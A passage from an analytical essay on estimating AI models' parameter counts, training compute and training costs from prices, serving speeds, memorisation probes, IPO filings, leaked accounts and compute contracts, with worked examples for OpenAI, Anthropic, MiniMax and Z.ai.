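That limit also depends on the hardware. Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* calculates the largest model that could produce up to 80 tokens per second, assuming 4-bit parameters and a threefold speedup from software. It gives about 1.3 trillion total parameters on H100 servers and 20 trillion on racks of the newer GB300. An analyst who doesn't know which chips a service uses can't infer much about the model's size from its speed alone.

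### How big were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet?

Epoch AI used this kind of reasoning in December 2024, when Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argued that the leading models had shrunk by roughly a factor of ten since GPT-4. The evidence on closed models came from their prices and speeds:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
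| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | At most about 55 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | $10 | 100 to 150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | About 60 |

Erdil modeled how fast and how cheaply H200 chips, at $3 an hour, could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. GPT-4o had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters in total, to run comfortably above 100 tokens per second at OpenAI's price. Erdil warned that this "could easily be off by a factor of 2". A very well-tuned system might just have served the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's price and speed without a loss. Anthropic presumably charged more than its costs, so Sonnet was probably smaller, and Erdil guessed 400 billion parameters. Both estimates rely on the leaked description of GPT-4, so any errors in it would carry over.

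Erdil estimated parameter counts but not training compute. If we assume that all of Sonnet's 400 billion parameters are active and that it was trained on 40 tokens for each, the formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP. That is close to the 3.6e25 that Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores, and it fits Amodei's remark about "a few $10M's". But 120 tokens per parameter would give 1.2e26, which is too high for his remark even with generous assumptions about prices. If Sonnet were a mixture of experts with an eighth of its parameters active, 120 tokens per active parameter would give only 1.8e24. The first estimate matches the other evidence because we chose both the active share and the token ratio knowing the answer.

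### Nesov's guesses for Claude Opus 4.x

Nesov's estimates for Anthropic's Opus 4 series, which he labels as guesses, show what happens when the chain of inference has to be revised.

Nesov worked mostly in the other direction, from training compute to model size. He guessed that Anthropic had trained the original model on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic, which gave 3e26 FLOP. He started with a ratio of 40 training tokens per active parameter, which Meta had found to be about optimal for Llama 3 405B, and tripled it because he expects a mixture-of-experts model with an eighth of its parameters active to need more data. Solving 6 × 120 × N² = 3e26 gives about 650 billion active parameters. He then used the price and the presumed margin to check whether Anthropic could plausibly be serving a model of that size.

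In December 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that most of its models from that year had used no more than 1e26 FLOP, Nesov posted a revision in a comment under backslashN's post:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Implied training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Implied training compute | 3.0e26 FLOP | 7.3e25 FLOP |
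| Utilization when serving | 0.6 to 0.7 | About 0.4 |
| Training arithmetic | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training hardware, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |

Cutting the parameter count by 31% roughly halves the estimated compute, because the formula squares it. Halving the number of training tokens per parameter halves the estimate again, for a fourfold reduction in total. Both changes are modest, given that nobody outside Anthropic knows the model's size or token ratio.

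The row on serving utilization shows why Nesov couldn't tell from the price that his earlier guess needed revising. A smaller model is cheaper to serve, so at the same price it would have given Anthropic a higher margin than he believed it had. To keep the margin at the level he believed, Nesov assumed that Anthropic used its chips less efficiently. The cost of an input token is proportional to active parameters divided by utilization, which gives 650 ÷ 0.6 = 1,083 for the earlier guess and 450 ÷ 0.4 = 1,125 for the revision, a difference of 4%. He also considered keeping 120 tokens per parameter and halving the model. That would have required a utilization of about 0.3, and 325 ÷ 0.3 is again 1,083, so all three versions fit the same price and margin.

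The revision cuts the compute estimate fourfold but the cost only about twofold, from about $213 million to $102 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization. The cost falls less because the earlier guess assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic assumed in the revision.

### Do prices follow size?

Open models offer a way to test the first link, because their sizes are public and many companies sell access to them. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* lists what one such company, Fireworks, charged in June 2025 (*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used these prices to compare models). If we take Llama 3.1 405B as the reference and assume that price is proportional to active parameters, we get:

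| Model | Actual active parameters | Price per million input tokens | Active parameters implied by price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | $3.00 | (reference) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | $0.90 | 122 billion |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | $0.22 | 30 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | $3.00 | 405 billion |

Two of the three estimates are within a factor of two. The third is 11 times too high, and squaring it would make the compute estimate 120 times too high. Output prices give worse estimates, since R1 cost $8 per million output tokens and the Llama model $3. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, and holding them all in memory costs money even when most are idle. That can't fully explain R1's price, though, because Qwen3 is also a mixture of experts and was cheap.

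*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a broader comparison of companies that host open models, likewise found that models with similar numbers of active parameters can have quite different prices. It also found that many hosts charge close to a model's official price, so agreement among hosts is weak evidence of what the model costs to serve.

Closed models have no competing hosts, so the developer can set its own price. It may sell at a loss to win customers, or charge a high price because no rival has anything as good. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Opus 4.1 and $5 for Opus 4.5. An analyst who assumed a constant margin would conclude that the newer model was a third of the size and took a ninth of the training compute, but Anthropic might instead have moved to cheaper hardware or accepted a lower margin.

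A higher price sometimes pays for more computation per answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives OpenAI's September 2026 list prices as $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 and $180 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on obscure facts, a rough guide to their size, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored barely higher than GPT-5.5. The higher price is therefore more likely to reflect longer reasoning before each answer than a sixfold difference in size, which would mean a 36-fold difference in training compute.

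List prices also leave out discounts for repeated prompts and for work that can wait, so the average customer pays less than the analyst assumes. The serving cost also depends on how busy the service is. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test where raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. Misjudging the traffic by that much would change a compute estimate nearly sevenfold.

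### What the developer can change without telling anyone

Speculative decoding is the software speedup in Nesov's calculation. A small, fast model, or an extra part of the large one, guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. If it accepts three tokens per pass on average, it generates text three times as fast without being any smaller. Suppose an analyst measures 60 tokens per second. Erdil's square-root rule, with Llama 3 8B as the starting point, gives about 360 billion parameters. If speculative decoding tripled the speed, the model was making only 20 passes per second, and the rule gives 3.2 trillion. The ninefold difference in size becomes an 81-fold difference in compute. Few analysts would trust the rule so far from its starting point, and developers often serve models more slowly than they could, but overlooking speculative decoding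 leads to underestimates.

Low-precision arithmetic has a similar effect. A developer can store each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which reduces the data to be read and speeds up arithmetic on chips that support the format. If the analyst assumes 16 bits and the developer uses 8, the true model could be twice as large for the same price and speed, and its training compute four times as high. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, a 2026 analysis of how much AI the world's chips can serve, assumes 4-bit parameters and uses an open model, Kimi K2.6, as its example. It cautions that the results depend on the number format and speculative decoding settings, and that little is known about the design of closed frontier models.

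Different models may also answer requests sent to the same model name, because a developer can send easy requests to a smaller model or replace the original with a compressed copy. Li cites a check of 31 services that offered Llama models, which found that 11 gave answers that didn't match the statistical pattern of Meta's original weights. Timings averaged over several models don't describe any one of them, and each model came from a separate training run.

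### Training past the optimal ratio

Even a perfect value for N leaves the token ratio, and published figures for it vary about as much as everything else in the chain. The Chinchilla rule says 20 tokens per parameter and Meta's work on Llama 3 says 40. The post *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that 240 might be optimal for a very sparse model such as DeepSeek-V3. The ratios that developers actually used, calculated from disclosed or leaked figures, can be higher still:

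| Model | Training tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 |
| GPT-4 (leaked figures) | 47 |
| Apertus-70B | 214 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 |

Someone who knew that DeepSeek-V3 had 37 billion active parameters and applied the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter would estimate its training compute at 1.6e23 FLOP, a twentieth of the true figure. Using Nesov's ratio of 120 tokens per parameter would still give less than a third of the true figure.

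This error is systematic, because developers train small models for longer to save on serving costs. Erdil gives the example of Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, which have the same number of parameters and so should cost about the same to serve, although Llama 3 took far more compute to train. A low price therefore suggests that the developer trained well past the optimal ratio, and an analyst who combines the small N with an "optimal" r will underestimate the training compute. Nesov adds in his comment that OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep training existing models on more text between releases, which raises the compute without changing the size, and hence the serving cost. The formula also omits reinforcement learning.

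### Measuring size without the price

Several researchers have tried to infer a model's size from its outputs, without relying on economics. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang et al., 2026) combines response times with the token probabilities that some services report. Its parameter estimates were off by about 53% on average for open models with more than 3 billion parameters.

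*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a lower bound on a model's size from how accurately it supplies the next word in 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. Larger models are better at this when they have memorized the text, and Nikolić used open models of known size to convert accuracy into a lower bound. For Claude Opus 4.6, the bound is 433 billion total parameters. When tested on 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, the bounds were always correct but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true count, so Opus 4.6 could have 500 billion parameters or 4 trillion. Both of Nesov's guesses are well above the lower bound.

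Li estimates a model's parameter count from how many obscure facts it knows, because a model can reason its way to many answers but has to store an obscure fact. Li asked models about 1,400 such facts and calibrated the scores on 93 open models. Li puts the uncertainty of inference from price and speed at more than a factor of two, and concedes that the fact test is less certain, with a 90% range of about 3.2-fold in either direction. If compute scales with the square of parameter count, the range for compute is about tenfold in either direction. The estimates also drop oddly from about 1.3 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8, which Li attributes to the newer model declining to answer more often.

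The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had nearly 10 trillion parameters. Two readers reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, removing ambiguous questions and correcting a scoring rule that had inflated small models' scores. Their changes lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They didn't believe that number either, and presented it as a sign of how sensitive the method was. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The current version of the paper gives 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

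All three methods estimate total parameters, but the compute formula needs active ones, so the analyst still has to guess what share of the parameters is active for each token. Nesov assumes an eighth for the largest models of 2026. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, objected that open models had moved to about a twentieth or a thirtieth and asked why closed models would not have done the same. For a model of known total size, going from an eighth to a thirtieth cuts the compute estimate by a factor of 14 if the number of training tokens per active parameter stays the same, or by a factor of 7 if it doubles.

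## What do investor documents and company accounts show?

An analyst who starts from a company's accounts already has a dollar amount and must work out how much of it went into one model. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This figure is more reliable than any leak or podcast remark about the company's costs, but it is a total for the whole company.

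### Which documents deserve the most trust?

Audited annual accounts in a registered prospectus are the strongest evidence. The auditor, an outside accounting firm, tests samples of the company's invoices, contracts and payments, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of errors large enough to matter to an investor. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can also sue the company over an important false statement in its registration statement, without having to prove that it meant to deceive them. Directors, underwriters and auditors can be liable too.

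Neither safeguard does much to ensure that the cost of a single model is accurate. By a common rule of thumb, an error is important only if it exceeds 0.5 to 1% of revenue. For a company with $13 billion of revenue, that is $65 million to $130 million, so an error nearly as large as the $140 million cost of the illustrative 1e26 FLOP run could be treated as unimportant. Auditors also check only what the company reports, and no accounting rule requires developers to report the cost of each model.

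The SEC doesn't vouch for the numbers either. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and a warning that the preliminary text may change. According to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), the interim statements for 2026 are unaudited. Anthropic therefore risks lawsuits if the $8.945 billion figure is wrong, but no auditor has given an opinion on it.

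OpenAI's accounts for 2025 are the reverse case, audited but leaked. The journalist Ed Zitron published them and the Financial Times verified them. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, relays the headline figures:

| OpenAI, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.07 billion |
| Costs | $34 billion |
| Operating loss | $20.92 billion |
| Net loss | $60.4 billion |

An auditor has tested these numbers, and a second newsroom has checked them. But OpenAI didn't publish them in a prospectus for a public share offering, so readers have less legal protection.

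Figures that companies show to private investors usually reach the public through reporters, often without the definitions that came with them. Anthropic's filing allows a test of how accurate such reports are. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written while the registration statement was still confidential, collected what the press had reported:

| Anthropic, 2026 | Reported before the filing | In the filing |
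|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue | $4.8 billion | $4.731 billion |
| Second-quarter revenue (projected) | $10.9 billion | $11.555 billion |
| Second-quarter operating profit (projected) | $559 million | $974 million |

The result for the finished quarter was off by about 1%, which is excellent for a secondhand number. The revenue projection was 6% too low and the profit projection 43% too low. Profit is the difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either becomes a large error in the profit. The same thing happens when an analyst subtracts estimated inference costs from total compute costs to estimate training costs.

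A supplier's filing is hard to place on a single scale. SpaceX faces legal consequences if its prospectus misstates what Anthropic pays it, so the payment is about as reliable as anything in Anthropic's own filing. But the supplier sees only its own contract and may not know what its customer runs on the chips. For estimating the cost of a model, I would rank the documents like this:

| Document | What supports the figure | Main weakness |
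|---|---|---|
| Audited annual accounts in a prospectus | Audit and securities liability | Totals for the whole company |
| Unaudited interim accounts in a prospectus | Securities liability | The same, and later corrections are more likely |
| Leaked audited accounts | Audit, plus reporters' checks | Explanatory notes may be missing |
| Past results shown to investors | The company's own records | Definitions get lost on the way to the reader |
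| Projections shown to investors | Management's expectations | The money may never have been spent |
| A supplier's filing | Securities liability for its own sales | One contract, with no view of how the customer used it |

### What is inside Anthropic's compute line?

*Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, adds third-quarter figures from the amended filing of November 2. The figures below for the first two quarters are calculated from the half-year total and the company's ratio of revenue to compute.

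| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | $2.545 billion | $4.381 billion | $0.58 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.731 billion | About $3.4 billion | About $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.555 billion | About $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.956 billion | $9.863 billion | $1.72 |

Sacra doesn't separate training costs from inference costs. It cautions that the compute line includes spending beyond serving customers, so the last column doesn't measure what Anthropic earns on each request. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, also treats compute as a single expense, the company's largest.

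The illustrative training run of 1e26 FLOP, at $140 million, equals 1.6% of Anthropic's compute expense for the first half of 2026. From the company total alone, an analyst can conclude only that no single model used more than $8.945 billion of compute in those months, a limit too high to be of much use. To lower it, the analyst would have to subtract spending on inference, experiments, and the other models that Anthropic was training at the time.

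### Training or inference?

The documents that best separate training from other computing costs are less reliable than a prospectus. In September 2024, OpenAI shared its financial figures with potential investors, and journalists saw them. Epoch AI used their reports to break down OpenAI's computing costs for that year: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years".

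When a company amortizes a cost, it spreads the cost over several years, so each year's accounts include only part of it. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, so it counted the $1 billion as $2 billion of computing bought in 2024. Because nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company separated "training" from "research", Epoch AI added the $2 billion to the $3 billion, for a total of $5 billion in research and development (R&D). In a later analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI repeated that the meaning of the research line was unclear.

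If OpenAI was spreading the research cost over three years, the R&D total would be $6 billion. If the $1 billion was already the full amount, the total would be $4 billion. The $3 billion may also include more than compute. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, from Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, quotes a passage from The Information that describes OpenAI's training costs as including other expenses, such as payments for data. The compute cost is lower than $3 billion by any amount that went to publishers.

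Epoch AI warns that the documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, but it found the totals plausible. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion that year and lost a lot of money, which is consistent with computing costs of more than $6 billion. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would have left a margin of about 50% on that revenue. The inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so it doesn't cover every user of GPT-4o.

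The leaked accounts for 2025 allow a rougher split. Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is mainly the expense of serving customers, and close to half of the whole $34 billion, or nearly $17 billion. If serving customers cost no more than the $13.07 billion they paid, Microsoft received at most $10.6 billion for it. The other $6 billion or so must have come under headings such as R&D, and much of it was presumably for training and research compute. It may also include other payments between the two companies, which have had a revenue-sharing agreement.

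### Experiments or final runs?

To find out how much of OpenAI's $5 billion went into finished models, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. This window is three months later than the spending period because developers pay for training before they release a model.

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI knew more about the cluster than about the FLOP, so it multiplied chips by time by price:

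| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3 |

The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour. They give 185 million chip-hours and $392 million, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of about $400 million. The run would cost $130 million if every input were at its low value and $1.19 billion if every input were at its high value, but the three inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. If the errors are independent and symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the middle 80% of outcomes runs from about $205 million to $750 million.

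At 40% utilization, 185 million chip-hours also imply 2.6e26 FLOP. The estimate of the cluster's size is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, so this compute estimate is largely independent of the much lower one based on benchmark scores.

For the other models Epoch AI started from ranges of FLOP and used standard assumptions to convert them into dollars. The costs here use $2 an hour and 40% utilization:

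| Models | Training compute, 10th to 90th percentile | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP | $14 to $70 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 1e24 to 1e25 FLOP | $1.4 to $14 million |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP | $1.4 to $140 million |
| Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 | 1 to 30% of the models they started from | Up to $25 million |
| Updates of GPT-4o, such as its image generator | 1 to 100% of GPT-4o | Up to $70 million |

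The estimates for Sora Turbo span a factor of a hundred because hardly anything is known about it. This uncertainty has little effect on the total, because GPT-4.5 accounts for most of it. Even with every row at its maximum and GPT-4.5 at $1.19 billion, the final runs would have cost about $1.5 billion, or 30% of R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a much lower central estimate of 9.6%, or about $480 million.

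The remaining 90% paid for trial runs at smaller scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. If the Wall Street Journal was right that OpenAI carried out at least two large runs for Orion, this share also includes the cost of the one that didn't become GPT-4.5. A reader of the accounts can't tell a failed run that cost half a billion dollars from small experiments that cost the same in total.

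### Do the Hong Kong prospectuses confirm the pattern?

One company's figures for one year could be an exception. In January 2026, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), listed their shares in Hong Kong. Their prospectuses include figures for R&D compute, which Anthropic's single line would not provide on its own, but not the cost of each final training run. Denain and Wu estimated those costs from the training compute of the companies' models, most of which have published designs.

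They again compared spending with models released a quarter later. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share in final runs | Final runs | R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $8.10 |
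| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $4.40 |

Final runs were a minority of the spending at all three. The ratios in the last column are all higher than the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used to estimate the compute for a model's whole development from its final run. Part of the difference arises because a company's R&D budget also covers basic research and abandoned projects that nobody would assign to a particular model. These are also ratios of dollars, and Denain and Wu point out that experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so a dollar of experiments buys fewer FLOP and the ratio in FLOP is lower than the ratio in dollars.

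The percentages are rough because they depend on assumptions about hardware. Denain and Wu assumed H800 chips at $1.50 to $3 an hour and a pre-training utilization of 15 to 35%, which is lower than usual because the H800 exchanges data more slowly than the H100. DeepSeek's published hours for V3, also trained on H800s, imply a utilization of 33% of the chip's 16-bit peak. If MiniMax and Z.ai matched that, their final runs cost less than the central estimates and made up an even smaller share.

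Errors in the assumed price or utilization don't cancel out across models. In each of their 50,000 simulated outcomes, Denain and Wu drew one price and one utilization and applied them to every model, reasoning that both depend on the market and the period. This is sensible, because an analyst who has the market price wrong has it wrong for every model.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu defended their middle value of $18 million by noting that the Hailuo products brought in about a third of the company's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6 to 24%. That estimate is too low, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the total.

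The weak point in the estimate for Z.ai is the company's disclosure. Z.ai reported the fees it paid to outside computing services for R&D, but it also owns and leases some equipment. If it trained models on that equipment, the R&D total is too low and the share is too high.

Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. We can't conclude much from three companies with such wide ranges, and an analyst has no good basis for choosing 10% over 20% for a company that hasn't disclosed its R&D compute.

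### One model or several?

An analyst could use OpenAI's 2024 ratios to subtract inference from Anthropic's $8.945 billion in two ways, but the results differ widely. About 74% of OpenAI's compute spending went to R&D, and the same share for Anthropic would be $6.6 billion. But OpenAI also took in about $2.06 of revenue for each dollar it spent on inference. At that ratio, Anthropic would have spent $7.9 billion on inference, leaving only $1.0 billion.

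| Assumption about inference | Anthropic's R&D compute | Final runs at OpenAI's 9.6% | Final runs at MiniMax's 22.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same revenue per dollar of inference as OpenAI | $1.0 billion | $98 million | $231 million |
| Same R&D share as OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $631 million | $1.5 billion |

The highest figure is 15 times the lowest. Anthropic had far more revenue relative to its compute than OpenAI had in 2024, so 74% is probably too high for Anthropic. The other assumption could easily overstate how much it costs Anthropic to serve its models. A published split between training and inference would remove most of this range.

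Even if we knew the exact total spent on final runs, we would have to divide it among models to estimate the cost of each. The range in the table would pay for anywhere from less than one run of 1e26 FLOP to about 11. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used 1e26 FLOP or less, which is consistent with several runs in six months but doesn't show how many there were.

Product names are a poor guide to the number of training runs. Sacra lists Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's lineup, but Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards and rules on who may use them. Denain and Wu counted a base model only once when a company had also released a version with further training. Dividing the total equally among models would also be wrong. By Epoch AI's central estimates, GPT-4.5 accounted for about four-fifths of OpenAI's spending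 on final runs for its released models, and the other models together cost about $80 million.

Timing causes a further error. Some of Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 was for models that it released in the second half, and some models released in early 2026 must have used money from the 2025 budget. When spending doubles in a few quarters, as Anthropic's did, shifting the period measured by three months changes the cost estimate considerably.

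### What SpaceX disclosed about its customer

SpaceX owns the computing clusters that Elon Musk's xAI built, and its 2026 IPO prospectus gave the price of a contract to supply Anthropic with computing capacity. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the capacity as more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts of power.

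A month has about 730 hours, so 220,000 chips supply 161 million chip-hours, which puts the price at $7.80 per chip-hour. That is almost four times the $2 in the usual illustration. At this price, the run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $550 million.

The price could be this high for several reasons. Some of the chips may be newer than the H100 and do more work in an hour, which would lower the cost per FLOP. The monthly payment might cover capacity that isn't in the chip count. Or Anthropic may have paid a lot for computers it needed immediately. In its amended S-1, Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. It said the short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. The $5.0 billion was half of that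 quarter's compute expense. Anthropic's compute spending rose by more than three-quarters from the second quarter to the third, and higher prices must explain some of the increase.

The SpaceX contract could be part of that short-term compute even though it runs for years, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice (Your AI Reference, 2026, relaying a CNBC report on the prospectus). At the full rate it would cost $3.75 billion a quarter, which fits within the $5.0 billion. We can't tell from these figures how Anthropic classified it.

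Morningstar reports that an earlier draft of SpaceX's prospectus gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for building the first two clusters at the Colossus II site, a figure SpaceX later removed. Morningstar calculated from it that SpaceX would earn back its investment in AI infrastructure in under a month, which can't be right if the investment includes the chips. At that rate, a 300-megawatt site would cost $810 million, or about $3,700 per GPU if it holds 220,000 GPUs. A single H100 with its share of the server and network costs around ten times as much. The removed figure almost certainly covers only buildings, power and cooling, so an analyst who used it as the price of a cluster would greatly underestimate the training cost.

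A supplier's figure gives a minimum for what its customer spent. Zitron reported that Amazon Web Services billed Anthropic $1.35 billion for 2024, while The Information had reported that Anthropic spent $1.5 billion that year on servers for training alone. Zitron took this as a sign that Anthropic's total computing costs were well above what people believed. If both numbers are correct, at least $150 million of the training took place on another company's machines, and probably more, since Amazon's bill presumably included some inference. This is unsurprising, because Anthropic also rents from Google. The minimum can also rise quickly. The SpaceX contract is worth about $45 billion over three years, but according to Forlini, the two companies had signed deals for up to $120.5 billion by October.

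### Commitments, purchases and friendly prices

The largest numbers in these filings are promises about the future. Different articles gave different totals for Anthropic within eight days:

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Forlini, October 26 | $542 to $567 billion | Future compute and infrastructure |
| Tully, October 27 | $630 billion | Seven service and equipment contracts |
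| Nolan, November 2 | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in the amended filing |

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, adds that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, says Anthropic rushed to sign long contracts in an attempt to replace the expensive short-term capacity. The $895.4 billion is 48 times what Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026. Part of it isn't due until the 2040s, and none of it has yet been used to train a model. The $69.8 billion due within a year of September 30 is more informative, because it is well above the $39 billion a year that the third-quarter expense implies, but it includes payments for facilities and equipment that Anthropic will use for years.

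Buying chips causes the opposite problem, because most of the cost is missing from the year's expenses. When a company rents a cluster, the rent is an expense straight away. When it buys one, it records an asset (it "capitalizes" the purchase) and charges a part of the price to each year as depreciation. Take 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, including servers and networking:

| What the analyst looks at | Amount for the same cluster |
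|---|---|
| Cash paid in the year of purchase | $4 billion |
| Yearly depreciation over five years | $0.8 billion |
| Yearly rent at $2 per chip-hour | $1.75 billion |

Tully found that Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. The company was therefore renting almost all its compute, and the $8.945 billion leaves out little of what it spent on compute. But it has begun to lease dedicated data centers under a program called Anthropic Direct, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years before interest. Accounting rules treat some leases much like purchases made with borrowed money, so part of each payment counts as interest, which companies usually report separately from compute expense. From 2027 on, Anthropic's compute expense may therefore not be comparable with that of earlier years.

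Net losses are an even less useful measure of computing costs. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing, which cost it no cash.

The hourly price may not be a market price. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, own stakes in it and buy its models, as Forlini describes, and they also compete with it. Such a supplier can offer a discount to help a company it partly owns. It can also make part of its investment as cloud credits, which the developer then spends on the supplier's machines. The developer may record $1 billion of compute expense while paying less than that in cash, and if the credits are valued at list price, the expense exceeds what a customer who negotiated would have paid for the same chips. US rules require companies to disclose important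 dealings with related parties, but the price of a chip-hour can stay confidential.

OpenAI's large payments to Microsoft, a major shareholder, raise the same difficulty. If OpenAI rented chips for $1.20 an hour when the market price was $2, each dollar bought two-thirds more computing than an outsider would assume. An estimate of training compute based on the company's spending would be 40% too low.

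### From dollars and megawatts to chips

A developer's spending is often more useful for estimating how much computing power it has than for estimating the cost of training one model. Epoch AI keeps data on AI companies' revenue, funding, staff and compute, and a separate list of more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers. Researchers can estimate a developer's computing power from either its spending or its hardware.

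An analyst can convert spending into a number of chips by dividing it by the price of a chip-hour and then by the hours in the period. At $2 an hour, OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 would have rented about 285,000 H100s for the whole year. Epoch AI's price range of $3 to $1.50 gives 190,000 to 380,000. OpenAI still used older chips that year, so these figures are H100 equivalents, not a count of machines. GPT-4.5's 185 million chip-hours are about 7% of the total at $2 an hour, which agrees with Epoch AI's finding that final training runs made up a small share of spending.

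To estimate the number of chips from power, the analyst divides a site's capacity by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, network and cooling. PitchBook's figures for the SpaceX contract imply 1.36 kilowatts per GPU, about twice the 700 watts that an H100 is rated to draw by itself. At that rate, a site of 100 megawatts has room for about 73,000 such chips. If nobody has published the capacity, satellite images can help, because they show cooling equipment and electrical substations, whose size depends on how much power the site can use. For the Goodyear cluster, Epoch AI combined its analysis of such images with a third party's estimate, and its estimate still ranged from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s.

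Neither method shows how much of a building's capacity was in use or what its chips were doing. A building may stand half empty for months after its cooling is in place, and several customers may share it. Newer chips also do more arithmetic per watt, so the same power capacity can support different amounts of computation.

Estimates from spending and from power are most useful together, because only the first depends on price. At $2 per chip-hour, Anthropic's compute expense for the first half of 2026 would have paid for about a million H100s, which would need 1.4 gigawatts. At the $7.80 implied by the SpaceX contract, it would have paid for 265,000, which would need less than 0.4 gigawatts. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google and AMD, so the actual conversion is more complicated. But a reliable figure for the power available to the company in those months would show which price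 was closer, and therefore how much computing each dollar in the S-1 bought.

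## How are estimates graded and pieces of evidence combined?

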